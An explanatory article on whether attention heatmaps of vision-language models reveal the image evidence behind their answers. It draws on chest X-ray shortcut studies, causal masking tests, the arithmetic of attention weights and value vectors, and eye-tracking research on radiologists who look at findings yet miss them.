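# Does where a model looks reveal what it uses to decide?

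## What an attention map is and what it means to use part of an image

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Most are transformers, neural networks that process their input as a sequence of vectors (tokens) and let each token draw on others through an operation called attention. The attention weight, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much one token draws on another. An attention map plots these weights over the image as a heatmap. Many readers take its bright areas to be where the model looked before it answered, but the map alone doesn't establish whether the answer depended on those areas.

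Suppose a chest X-ray shows fluid at the base of one lung (a pleural effusion) and has a hospital's label in the corner. A user asks a model whether there is fluid. It answers yes, and its attention map highlights the fluid. The model may have based its answer on the fluid, as the map suggests. It could also have produced the same answer and map while relying on the label, because that hospital X-rays many patients with fluid, or without using the image, because the correct answer to such questions is usually yes.

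A model could well use the label, because hospitals differ in their patients. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied image classifiers, which output a diagnosis rather than text. In their data, 46.1% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had an effusion, against 11.9% of those from the US National Institutes of Health, so knowing the hospital alone changes the odds of an effusion considerably. They trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that COVID-19 detectors relied on similar confounding factors and failed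 in new hospitals. The problem also affects question answering. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of medical image questions, lists markers for the viewing angle and for portable scanners among the features that correlate with disease severity or with the expected answer.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) put 2,548 yes-or-no questions to a set of open models. One of them, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question it answered, whatever the X-ray. A medical language model that received only the text of the questions scored 55.3%, higher than two of the models that also received the image, and it scored 91.8% on the 452 questions for which the finding was always present. They also found evidence that some models sometimes use the fluid. When they blacked out an area that radiologists had marked as effusion,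 Qwen3-VL-32B changed 25.0% of its correct answers and Gemma-4-26B changed 5.9%.

### From image to answer

A vision-language model starts by cutting the image into small square patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a plain transformer can classify images given as a sequence of such patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A transformer called the vision encoder turns each patch into a vector. The encoder's attention layers mix information among the patches, so the vector for a patch over the lung may also contain information about the heart or the label in the corner.

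A connector then converts these vectors into a form that a language model can process. In LLaVA, an early and much-studied design from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the connector is a single matrix that projects each image vector into the space the language model uses for words. Qwen3-VL, a more recent family of open models, instead uses a small neural network that merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The connector's outputs are the image tokens, which enter the language model in one sequence with the question's tokens. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-VL they enter in the same way as any other token.

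The language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which tokens draw on one another, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state. A token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so when the image precedes the question, information flows from the image tokens to the text tokens. The last text token's final hidden state determines the next word. Some models instead bring in visual features through separate cross-attention layers. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, note that interpretability research has mostly dealt with the projection design.

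The attention step is a weighted average. From each token's hidden state the layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token up to and including *i*, and divides each product by the square root of the key's length, which keeps the scores on a moderate scale. It then applies the softmax function: raise *e* to the power of each score and divide by the total. The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. For a reading token *i* and a source token *j*, it gives the weight

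$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

where $q_i$ is the query of the reading token, $k_j$ the key of the source token and $d_k$ the number of entries in a key. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The step's output for token *i* is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Since that output depends on the values as well as the weights, a large weight can go with a small influence. And since the weights must sum to 1, they have to go somewhere even when nothing in the image bears on the question; some tokens, the attention sinks, collect a great deal of weight whatever the question is.

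Every layer contains many attention heads, which run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices and therefore its own weights.

Some newer architectures feed image features into the language model at more than one point. Qwen3-VL, for example, also takes features from intermediate layers of the vision encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the image tokens in the language model's first three layers, a scheme called DeepStack. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) sent different versions of one photograph through the main entry and the later entries, such as a red bus through the main entry and a blue one through the later ones, and asked for the color. In the original DeepStack model, recoloring the object at the later entries alone changed 63% of the answers about it, while recoloring it at the main entry alone changed 5%. In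 Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, recoloring at the main entry changed 65% to 74% of the answers, and recoloring at the later entries changed none. Past the first layers, an attention weight on the bus's token applies to a mixture of features from both sources, which a heatmap cannot separate.

### Drawing the map

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, each with many heads, and every head has a different set of attention weights for every text token. The model therefore has no single attention map, and anyone who draws one has to choose which weights to use.

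Papers differ in which text tokens and layers they use to draw an attention map. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim et al., 2025) draws maps for single words, so the map for "bird" shows where that token's weights fall in the image. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan et al., 2026) averages the weights over all answer tokens and all heads, one layer at a time. It rescales the result so that the weights on the image sum to 1, and keeps only the top 30% of the attention when counting separate bright spots. For chest X-rays, *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) takes the weights from the last text token to 256 image tokens, averages them over all heads and over layers 10 to 20, and cuts the map off at the 90th percentile. *AnswerMap* (2026) compares three versions: the single layer that did best on 200 trial examples, the last layer,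 and attention rollout, which combines the weights of successive layers to trace them back to the input.

These choices can determine what the map shows. Sadanandan and Behzadan checked how often the brightest point of a map fell inside the outline radiologists drew around a finding. Using the same X-rays and the same fine-tuned version of Google's MedGemma-4B, they found that it did so in 42.9% of cases with averaged raw attention and 0.3% with rollout.

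Averaging can also hide a sharp signal from a single head. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined all 144 heads of an image classifier and found one that, on a particular X-ray, put a weight of 0.346 on a single patch of text in the corner. Averaged with the eleven other heads in its layer, that head would contribute about 0.03. Rescaling hides how much of the total weight went to the image, so a map looks the same whether the image tokens received half of the attention or a hundredth. Smoothing can make the map look more detailed than the weights are. When a 16 by 16 grid is stretched to 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a 14-pixel square, and interpolation between cells produces soft contours that can seem to trace anatomy within those squares.

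### Four claims in one heatmap

Back at the X-ray, a bright patch over the fluid tempts a viewer into four claims at once. Each calls for a different check.

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The model attends to the region | Read the attention weights, for a stated token, layer and head |
| The region contains the evidence | Compare the map with the area that people marked (the evidence region) |
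| Changing the region would change the answer | Alter the region and ask again |
| The answer is right | Compare the answer with the true diagnosis |

Attending to the right region, using it and answering correctly do not always occur together. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports cases where the attention map picks out the correct region but the generated text describes it wrongly. On the 452 questions where the finding was present, LLaVA-Med-7B's "yes" was always correct, and hiding the marked region never changed it.

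Attention to the hospital label, like attention to the fluid, would not prove that the model uses it to decide. Muhumuza and Kalenzi found an attention head that favored the top-left corner over the center in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. When they painted over the corner text with a texture copied from the surrounding tissue, the head's weight on the corner fell in 79% of the images, so the text does attract the head. They then disabled the head (ablation) in a classifier trained for X-ray diagnosis. Predictions changed for 4.9% of the images in which the head had favored the corner and for 5.2% of the rest. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information. They may be right, but one would also expect these results if the label hardly mattered to the diagnosis. When they disabled three heads at once, the figures were 9.8% and 11.7%, which does not settle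 the question.

Only the claim about changing the region is about what the model used. The causal evidence consists of the parts of the input that change the output when they are altered, so finding it requires an intervention. The least specific intervention replaces the whole image. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each X-ray with that of another patient for whom the opposite answer was correct, and the models that responded consistently to the image changed about half of their correct answers. This kind of swap shows that the image matters, but not which part. Blacking out a region is more specific, but a black rectangle can disturb a model wherever it is placed. Hiding the area radiologists had marked changed 17.5% of Qwen3-VL-32B's correct answers across all findings, while hiding an area of the same size elsewhere, usually its mirror image on the other side of the chest, changed 13.5%,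 so most of the apparent effect was not specific to the marked area. Wang and colleagues instead use a counterfactual edit, in which software recolors one object, for example from red to green, and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. They keep only the cases in which the model is right about the original and wrong after the edit, so their results describe answers that did depend on the edited feature but cannot show how common such answers are.

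A model can "use" a region in two senses. The region is necessary if removing it, and nothing else, changes the answer. It is sufficient if the model gives the same answer from that region alone. Suppose the patient has fluid at the base of both lungs, and the model can answer yes from either side. Neither side is then necessary, and someone who hid one side at a time would conclude that the model used neither. The same happens if the fluid and the hospital label are each sufficient. In 176 of the 452 cases with marked regions in Lotfinia and colleagues' audit, the radiologists had drawn more than one box for the finding, but the mask covered only one. Counting only cases with a single box raised the share of changed answers from 29.8% to 37.6% for Gemma-4-26B, as expected if the other boxes were redundant, but lowered it from 17.5% to 13.3% for Qwen3-VL-32B.

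*AnswerMap* addresses sufficiency directly by cutting the image into horizontal and vertical strips, showing the model one strip at a time, and asking whether that strip contains the thing in question. Because the model sees only one strip, redundant evidence elsewhere in the image does not mask the result. However, asking whether a strip contains something is somewhat different from asking the user's original question.

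A map is faithful if it marks the causal evidence, and plausible if it marks what a person would expect, whether or not the model used it. The glow over the fluid is plausible, but it is faithful only if the fluid affected the answer. If the hospital label decided the answer, a map that lit up the label would be faithful and implausible, and a hospital would very much want to see it. Sadanandan and Behzadan set two conditions for faithfulness: the model has to use the image, and its attention has to fall on the regions whose removal changes the answer. LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, shows why both conditions matter. Its attention correlated weakly but positively with the effect of hiding patches (0.137 on a scale from −1 to 1), which on its own would count in its favor. But 99.1% of its answers stayed the same without the image, so the correlation was with effects close to zero.

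### Who can see attention

Attention weights exist only inside the running model. To read them, a person needs the model's parameters, which the developer must either publish or grant access to. Someone who uses a model through a company's interface sees the output and at most some output probabilities. *AnswerMap* needs no more than that, and its examples include maps for OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, for which an outsider could not have drawn an attention map. Even published parameters are not always enough. Sadanandan and Behzadan could not include the chest X-ray model CheXagent in their attention comparison because it does not expose the weights between text and image.

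Nearly all published evidence on attention maps therefore comes from open models of roughly 2 to 13 billion parameters. Mann and colleagues studied three models of 3 to 7 billion, and Wang and colleagues studied two of 7 billion. *AnswerMap* went up to 30 billion, which is unusual but still far below the 235 billion of the largest Qwen3-VL. Tests that change the image and check how the answer changes don't have this limit, and Lotfinia and colleagues ran theirs on models of up to 119 billion parameters. Applying the attention findings to the largest commercial systems is an extrapolation, and the opposite results that Du and colleagues obtained from models with the same basic design are a reason for caution.

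## Eye-tracking studies of experts who look at a target and miss it

An attention map looks much like the heatmaps that psychologists make of people's gaze, and much of its appeal comes from that likeness. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested whether people see what their eyes rest on. They often study radiologists, who search images for a living and sometimes miss things that are plainly there. Breast cancer screening misses 20% to 30% of cancers, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016). With an eye tracker, researchers can find out whether a radiologist who missed a target had looked at it.

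### What an eye tracker records

Most eye trackers shine infrared light at the eye, which produces a small reflection on the cornea. A camera films the reflection and the pupil, and software calculates where on the screen the person is looking from their relative positions. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) divides such a record into fixations, which are pauses on one spot for at least about a tenth of a second, and saccades, which are the jumps between them. The total time the eyes spend on a region is its dwell time. A gaze heatmap adds up fixations or dwell time over one or more viewings, which discards the order of the fixations.

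People see fine detail only near the point of fixation, so they move their eyes about four times a second. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which observers saw chest X-rays for 300 milliseconds, about as long as one fixation, and looked for nodules, small round spots that can be an early sign of lung cancer. The detection rate fell by half when the nodule was 5 degrees from the point of fixation, roughly the width of three fingers at arm's length. Since detection falls off gradually, researchers have to choose how close the gaze must come to a target for it to count as fixated. The lung studies reviewed in *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* (Van De Luecht and Reed, 2021) used limits from 1 to 3 degrees.

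Attention can also move while the eyes stay still. A driver watching the car ahead can keep track of a cyclist to one side. Psychologists call this covert attention, and Wu and Wolfe note that it shifts faster and more often than the eyes do. An eye tracker does not record it. Asking people where they looked is a poor substitute for eye tracking, since they remember little about it. In another experiment Wu and Wolfe describe, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought their eyes had rested. They were no more accurate than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked.

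### Three ways to miss a nodule

Kundel, Nodine and Carmody (1978) tracked the eyes of radiologists searching chest X-rays for nodules and sorted the misses into three kinds. In a search error, the eyes never landed on the nodule. In a recognition error, they landed within 2.8 degrees of it but stayed for less than 600 milliseconds. In a decision error, they stayed longer, but the radiologist still did not report the nodule. According to Brunyé and colleagues, about 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. So in about 70% of the misses, the eyes had been on the nodule. The study was small (Van De Luecht and Reed list two readers), but according to Wu and Wolfe, various other studies found similar proportions.

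"Recognition" and "decision" describe what the radiologist was presumably thinking, which an eye tracker cannot measure. Researchers infer it from how long the radiologist looked. They take a brief look to mean that the nodule did not stand out from the tissue around it, and a long look to mean that the radiologist noticed something and judged it harmless. Brunyé and colleagues object that a long look can also mean that the person is struggling to make out what is there. A radiologist who stares at a shadow for two seconds may never have recognized it as a possible nodule.

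Using one time limit for everything is also a problem because different abnormalities take different amounts of time to recognize, as Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) point out in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*. They describe a study in which radiologists talked aloud while searching X-rays with more than one abnormality, so that researchers could tell whether they had consciously considered a spot. By this measure, fewer of the misses were decision errors than the time limit had suggested. However, the radiologists also made fewer errors of this kind when they talked, so the method changed the behavior it was supposed to measure.

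Recognition errors and decision errors may not be distinct categories. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* (Williams and Drew, 2019) discusses a laboratory study that recorded eye movements over thousands of searches and used the data to set the viewing-time limit that separates the two. The limit was about a quarter of the value that radiology researchers usually use, and there was little sign of a qualitative break between short and long looks. The data fitted a model in which evidence about an item builds up while the eyes are on it, and the person reports the item once the evidence passes a threshold. If that is right, the two kinds of error differ only in how long the evidence had been building up when the eyes moved on. Some researchers set the limit at 1,000 milliseconds instead of 600, which reclassifies some decision errors as recognition errors.

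None of this affects the 70%, which depends on the distance limit but not on the time limit. It does vary with the kind of scan. Many scans are now stacks of slices that the radiologist scrolls through, such as computed tomography (CT) of the chest or tomosynthesis of the breast. Williams and Drew collected results for several of them:

| Scan and target | How the misses divided |
|---|---|
| Chest CT, lung nodules | Relatively few decision errors |
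| Virtual flight through the colon | Mostly recognition errors, almost no search errors |
| Breast tomosynthesis, tiny calcium deposits | About half search errors, half recognition errors |
| Breast tomosynthesis, masses | Mostly recognition errors |

Slices make it easier to judge a suspicious spot because ribs and vessels no longer lie on top of it, which would explain the drop in decision errors. They also give the radiologist far more to search, and a nodule of 4 to 10 millimeters takes up 0.01% or less of the volume of a typical chest CT. Some radiologists, called drillers, search by keeping their eyes on one part of the lung while scrolling quickly through the stack. Others, called scanners, look all over each slice before moving on. Search errors made up about 60% of the scanners' misses and 30% of the drillers', according to Van De Luecht and Reed. How often an expert looks at a target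 and misses it therefore depends on the image, the target and the method of search, so no single percentage from X-rays applies to human vision in general.

### The gorilla in the lung scan

In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, people counted the passes in a video of a basketball game, and many failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the players. Psychologists use the term inattentional blindness for failing to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked whether it also happens to experts doing their own job.

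Twenty-four radiologists looked for nodules in five chest CT cases. The last case included a picture of a gorilla, which was 48 times the size of an average nodule and appeared across five slices. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. People detected the gorilla easily in control conditions. Wu and Wolfe report that the radiologists who missed it spent nearly six seconds on the slices that contained it and looked at the gorilla for an average of 329 milliseconds. By the 600-millisecond rule, most of those who looked at it made recognition errors. If the rule is applied strictly, the eight who never looked straight at it made search errors.

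Wu and Wolfe attribute the result to what the radiologists were searching for. Someone looking for small, round, white spots attends to things with those features, and the gorilla was large, dark and irregular. The same selectiveness lets radiologists find a nodule in a stack of hundreds of slices.

Radiologists objected that gorillas do not occur in lungs, whereas a doctor looking for pneumonia knows that cancer is possible. Two lines of later work bear on this objection. In the first, Wolfe's laboratory had untrained observers search for three specific pictures and, at the same time, for anything in three broad categories, such as animals, hats or fruit. They missed more than 30% of the category targets, although they knew they were supposed to find them. The second line uses medical findings as the unexpected object. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five papers on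 inattentional blindness in radiology, and in some of them the object was clinically relevant, such as a large mass in the breast.

#### Does expertise help?

Drew, Võ and Wolfe also tested people with no medical training, and none of them noticed the gorilla. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, take this as a sign that medical experts are less prone to inattentional blindness than novices, perhaps because the search takes them less effort. Only four radiologists noticed the gorilla, which is little evidence for that claim, but skilled basketball players also noticed the gorilla in the basketball video more often than novices did.

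Robson and Tangen's own experiment found the opposite in one condition. They gave 40 professional fingerprint analysts and 40 novices six pairs of prints to compare, and hid a gorilla in the last pair. For half of the participants, the gorilla was a centimeter tall and near the edge of the print. Six of 20 analysts and four of 20 novices noticed it, a difference that chance could easily produce. For the other half, the gorilla covered nearly the whole print and was blended into the ridges as if the finger had pressed harder there. Nine of 20 novices noticed it, but only two of 20 analysts did.

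The analysts were far better at the task (93% correct, against 69%) and spent about twice as long on the print with the gorilla. Robson and Tangen suggest that analysts learn to ignore variations in pressure, because these variations don't help identify whose finger made the print, and that the analysts in the study ignored the gorilla for the same reason. The evidence is not strong, because the groups differed in age by about 20 years, and the difference in how many people noticed the gorilla was no longer significant when Robson and Tangen counted only those who mentioned it before anyone asked. But the result makes sense, because expertise should help people notice things that resemble what they look for in their job and make them less likely to notice things that resemble what they have learned to ignore.

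#### What "failed to see" means

Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022), in *Normal blindness*, try to explain all these cases together. They group the missed gorilla and the missed nodule with the typo that a proofreader passes over and the cyclist whom a driver does not notice at an intersection, and call them all "looked but failed to see" errors. In their account, the visual system cannot fully process everything in view at once, so it predicts, and much of what a person seems to see is a best guess from context. The guess is usually right, but when it is wrong, the proofreader sees the correctly spelled word and the driver sees an empty road. Wolfe and colleagues argue that processes which work well under most conditions are bound to produce some such misses. People with normal eyesight can make these errors, as Jeremy Wolfe's hospital explained in BWH Clinical & Research News (2022).

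Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) question whether one account can cover so much. Their reply, *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, distinguishes six things that "failing to see" might mean and discusses how experiments could separate them. The distinction matters here because most of these studies rely on what people report. *Normal blindness* concerns items that people fail to notice, but people may take in more than they say. In the experiments of *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, people who said they had noticed nothing unusual still did better than chance when they had to choose where the unexpected object had been or what color it was. They tended to say no when they were unsure. Some of the 20 radiologists may likewise have registered a dark shape without enough confidence, or enough interest, to mention it. There would still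 be a gap between looking at something and using it in the answer, and that gap matters to anyone reading an attention map.

### Detecting something without looking at it

Experts can also judge an image correctly without looking directly at the target. Wu and Wolfe describe a study in which radiologists saw chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes around the image. The radiologists still classified about 70% correctly, compared with nearly perfect performance when they had unlimited time. A follow-up tested exposures of up to half a second and found that, within that range, performance stopped improving after about 240 milliseconds.

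Radiologists viewed mammograms for between 250 milliseconds and two seconds each and judged whether they were normal. They did better than chance even at the shortest exposure. But when they then had to mark the most suspicious place on a blank outline of the breast, they did no better than chance, however confident they were that something was wrong. (Williams and Drew cite one study as an exception to this failure.) In a later experiment, the "abnormal" images showed the patient's other breast, which had no visible cancer, and radiologists could still tell them from normal ones more often than chance. They could also do so with mammograms taken three years before any overt sign of the disease. Wu and Wolfe conclude that the texture of the tissue is somehow abnormal and that experts have become sensitive to it.

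In these images, the evidence is spread over the tissue, and a tumor, where present, is only part of what the radiologist responds to. Neither a gaze heatmap nor an outline of the tumor could therefore identify the evidence. A study that scores a map against a region that experts marked assumes that the evidence lies within that region, which is reasonable for a nodule but not for a faint overall impression that something is wrong.

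Even when people look at the target, they may have detected it beforehand. Williams and Drew report that radiologists fixate 57% of breast cancers and 33% of lung cancers within the first second, which is too soon for a thorough search, so something must have guided their eyes there. Covert attention may have reached the spot first, or the spot may have stood out in peripheral vision because it was small, round and white. In that case the fixation confirms a detection that began away from the point of gaze, and a heatmap that correctly marks the evidence can still be misleading about when the person found it.

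Radiologists reading CT scans had less than a 1% chance of detecting a nodule if their gaze never came within 50 pixels of it, according to Van De Luecht and Reed. Looking nearby is therefore almost necessary for detecting small, faint targets, though it is not sufficient. In one CT study, radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average, but that portion included 75% of the nodules.

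### What dwell time is good for

Dwell time carries information about where targets are, even though a fixation does not prove that the person saw the target. In the X-ray studies that Van De Luecht and Reed reviewed, radiologists often looked longer at a nodule they then failed to report than at healthy tissue. They decided that a patch of normal lung was normal within the first second in 50% to 80% of cases. But they looked at 65% of the nodules they missed for more than a second, and their average dwell on the missed nodules they had fixated was 3.1 seconds.

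This pattern does not always hold. In another experiment in the same review, readers expected many nodules, and they spent 1.75 seconds on the ones they found and 0.31 seconds on the ones they missed. Brunyé and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists looked longer at spots they wrongly reported as nodules than at real nodules. A long look seems to indicate that a spot is hard to judge, which can happen for several reasons, including disease.

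Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski (1990) recorded radiologists' eyes during a first reading, then showed them the places where they had dwelt so that they could look again. Van De Luecht and Reed put the improvement from this kind of feedback at 16%. Wu and Wolfe describe it as telling the reader that they looked for a long time at a spot they did not mark, and asking whether they want to reconsider. Other kinds of feedback have done less well, and Wu and Wolfe cite experiments in which showing people where they had looked did not improve their search. Warning readers about unexamined areas is also a problem because experts skip some areas for good reason, just as someone looking for a pepper grinder does not need to check the kitchen floor.

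Dwell-time feedback picks out places for a person to check again, which doesn't require knowing what caused the radiologist's answer. An attention map could help in the same modest way without being faithful, provided that its bright areas contain overlooked findings more often than other areas do. Someone would have to test this for each model.

### GazeX, a model trained on radiologists' gaze

If gaze contains useful information, a model might learn from it. In *Seeing through experts' eyes*, Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build GazeX, a vision-language model for chest X-rays. It has 2 billion parameters and starts from Qwen2-VL, an open general-purpose model. The gaze data come from REFLACX, a set of 3,032 recordings of five radiologists dictating their findings while a tracker sampled their eye position a thousand times a second.

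Lee and colleagues connected gaze with findings by taking the fixations from the 2.5 seconds before the radiologist mentioned each abnormality. They turned these into a heatmap, grouped the bright areas into clusters, and computed a center and a bounding box for each cluster. They then trained GazeX to predict the clusters for a given finding, to produce findings and reports from short videos that show the clusters in the order the radiologist looked at them, and to put shuffled videos back in order.

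The trained model predicts fairly well where radiologists look. Agreement between its predicted center points and the real ones was 0.62 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. Heatmaps that Lee and colleagues drew from the predicted points and boxes had an average similarity of 0.872 with the radiologists' maps, compared with above 0.90 among the radiologists' own maps. The gaze training also seems to help with diagnosis, since removing any of the three tasks made the model's findings less accurate. On cases that several radiologists had read, GazeX missed 27% of the findings that a majority of them reported, compared with 20% for the average radiologist.

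Lee and colleagues describe the output as evidence that a clinician can verify. GazeX names a finding and marks a place, and the clinician can check whether the finding is there. But their experiments do not test whether GazeX itself relied on that place. The heatmaps come from coordinates that the model outputs, not from its attention weights, and a model can output the right coordinates for a bad reason, just as it can with the right word. Fluid collects at the base of the lung, so a model that outputs "effusion" because of a hospital's label could still mark the base of the lung. In one test, Lee and colleagues supplied the correct finding and asked only for the location, which makes it even easier to mark the right place from anatomy. Anatomy is unlikely to fully explain GazeX's results, though. A version of Qwen2-VL that they trained on the same boxes, without the rest of the gaze training,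 also received the correct findings, and its points correlated with the radiologists' at about 0.4, against 0.63 for GazeX.

The high similarity between heatmaps also needs a baseline. Radiologists spend most of their time on the lungs and heart, in the middle of the picture, so broad maps of any two chest X-rays will overlap a good deal. A useful baseline would be a map made without using the image, showing where radiologists look on average for each finding.

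The experiments that removed training tasks show that learning from gaze improved GazeX. To find out what it uses on a particular X-ray, researchers would have to hide the region it marks, with the same control that Lotfinia and colleagues used on other models. Even a positive result would not show that GazeX reads images as radiologists do, because the gaze data leave out much of how they read. The 2.5-second window keeps the looks that ended in a report but mostly leaves out those that ended in a miss, along with whatever radiologists take in through peripheral vision. Lee and colleagues leave it to future trials to measure whether GazeX helps radiologists miss fewer findings.

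### Where the comparison with attention weights breaks down

The studies of radiologists show that people can look at evidence without using it. Models can also attend to the right region and answer wrongly. Heatmaps of gaze and of model attention both depend on choices that the viewer does not see, such as the distance and time limits in eye tracking and the layers, heads and cut-offs in an attention map. But the human results cannot be used to estimate how often a model's attention differs from the evidence it uses, because gaze and attention weights are very different.

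A person looks at one place at a time, so a researcher can use the sequence of fixations to say that the radiologist looked at the heart first and the nodule two seconds later. A vision-language model has no single point of gaze, because its many heads distribute their weights over the image at once. One head may put most of its weight on the fluid while another in the same layer puts most of its weight on the hospital label. Averaging them gives a map with two bright areas, which on a gaze heatmap would mean that the person looked at both.

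People also see less detail away from the point where their eyes are fixed, so a radiologist whose gaze never came near a small nodule very probably did not detect it. In the usual model designs, every patch of an X-ray enters the model in equal detail, whatever the attention weights turn out to be. The vision encoder also mixes information among patches, so the model may get information about the nodule from another patch's token. A dark area on an attention map is therefore much weaker evidence that the model did not use that area than an unvisited area on a gaze map is that a person did not use it.

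A search error has no exact counterpart in a model. The softmax function gives every image token that comes before the question a weight above zero, however small, so no part of the image goes entirely unattended. If an analyst keeps only the top 30% of the weights, the remaining areas appear unattended only because of that cut-off.

Dwell time and attention weight also differ in kind. A radiologist who looks at a spot for longer has more time to gather evidence about it, which is why dwell time can indicate difficulty or doubt. A model spends no more time on a token with a large weight than on one with a small weight, so a large weight does not mean it gathered evidence there for longer.

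## Why a large attention weight can have a small effect

Attention weights are used directly in computing a model's answer, but each token contributes its weight times its value vector. A token with a large weight can therefore have little influence if its value vector is small. A heatmap doesn't show this because it displays only the weights.

### Weight times value

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote the attention step so that each token's contribution can be read off separately. A head multiplies its weighted sum of value vectors by one last matrix. Since that operation is linear, it makes no difference if one applies the matrix to each value vector first and adds them up afterwards. The head's output for reading token *i* is then

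$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = (x_j W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

where $x_j$ is the hidden state of source token *j* and $f(x_j)$ is its transformed value vector. The contribution of token *j* is a vector of length $\alpha_{ij}\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$.

Suppose an attention head attends to three patches of a photograph: blank wall, the object the question is about, and floor.

| Patch | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution | Share of total length |
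|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 9% |
| Object | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 78% |
| Floor | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 13% |

On a heatmap, the wall would be three and a half times as bright as the object, but the object, with 20% of the attention, supplies about 78% of the total length.

The length of a contribution doesn't determine its effect either, because direction also matters. Suppose another head puts a weight of 0.20 on a patch with the value vector (3, 0) and 0.30 on a patch with (−2, 0). The contributions, (0.6, 0) and (−0.6, 0), each have a length of 0.60 but add up to zero. Setting both weights to zero would leave the head's output unchanged, while setting only one to zero would shift it by 0.60. Later layers also respond to some directions more than others, so a long contribution may have no effect on the choice between "yes" and "no".

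How much this matters depends on the token. Kobayashi and colleagues measured BERT, an early transformer for text with 12 layers of 12 heads. The length of the value vectors typically varied by about 22% around a head's average, which would make the weight a tolerable guide for most words. In the most uneven head, though, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The clearest mismatch was at the separator, a marker placed after each passage in BERT's input. It received very large weights but had short value vectors, with a correlation of −0.69 between weight and length. Common words such as "the" also had shorter vectors, although attention weights were almost unrelated to how common a word was.

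*Focus Matters* (2026) reports a mismatch for small attention weights too, in vision-language models. The quarter of image tokens that received the least attention contributed more to the output of the attention step than their share of the weight would suggest, though they did not dominate it. The dark parts of a heatmap may therefore contribute more than their shading suggests.

### Before and after the attention step

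Softmax also makes large weights hard to interpret, because it depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same weights as scores of −8, −9 and −10, so a bright patch may be a strong match or only the best of several poor ones. The weights must also sum to 1, even when a head has nothing useful to collect. Before the measurements on BERT, other researchers had guessed that its heads put their weight on the separator in such cases, as a way of doing nothing. The separator's short value vectors support that guess. Kang and colleagues found image tokens in LLaVA that also receive large weights but contribute little.

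An attention weight also refers to a position in the sequence, and in the deeper layers that position no longer represents just one piece of the picture. By layer 15, an image token's hidden state has drawn on other image tokens in 14 layers, in addition to the mixing in the vision encoder. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured the consequences of such mixing in a small six-layer text model, which they trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and recorded how much the prediction changed. The attention weights correlated with these changes at 0.69 in the first layer and between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five.

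Image information can also reach the answer without passing directly from the image tokens to the token that produces it. The question's tokens can pick it up in one layer and hand it on in a later one. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested this in several LLaVA models by blocking attention between chosen groups of tokens, nine layers at a time, for questions about photographs that the models answered correctly. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, they found:

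- When the last token could not attend to the image, the probability of the correct answer hardly changed for most types of question.
- When the question's tokens could not attend to the image in the first few layers, that probability fell by about 60% on average.
- Blocking the same route around the tenth layer lowered it by about 21% for four of the six types of question.

The early drop came mainly from patches outside the object being asked about, and the later one from the object's own patches. The question's tokens apparently receive information about the whole scene first, then about the relevant detail.

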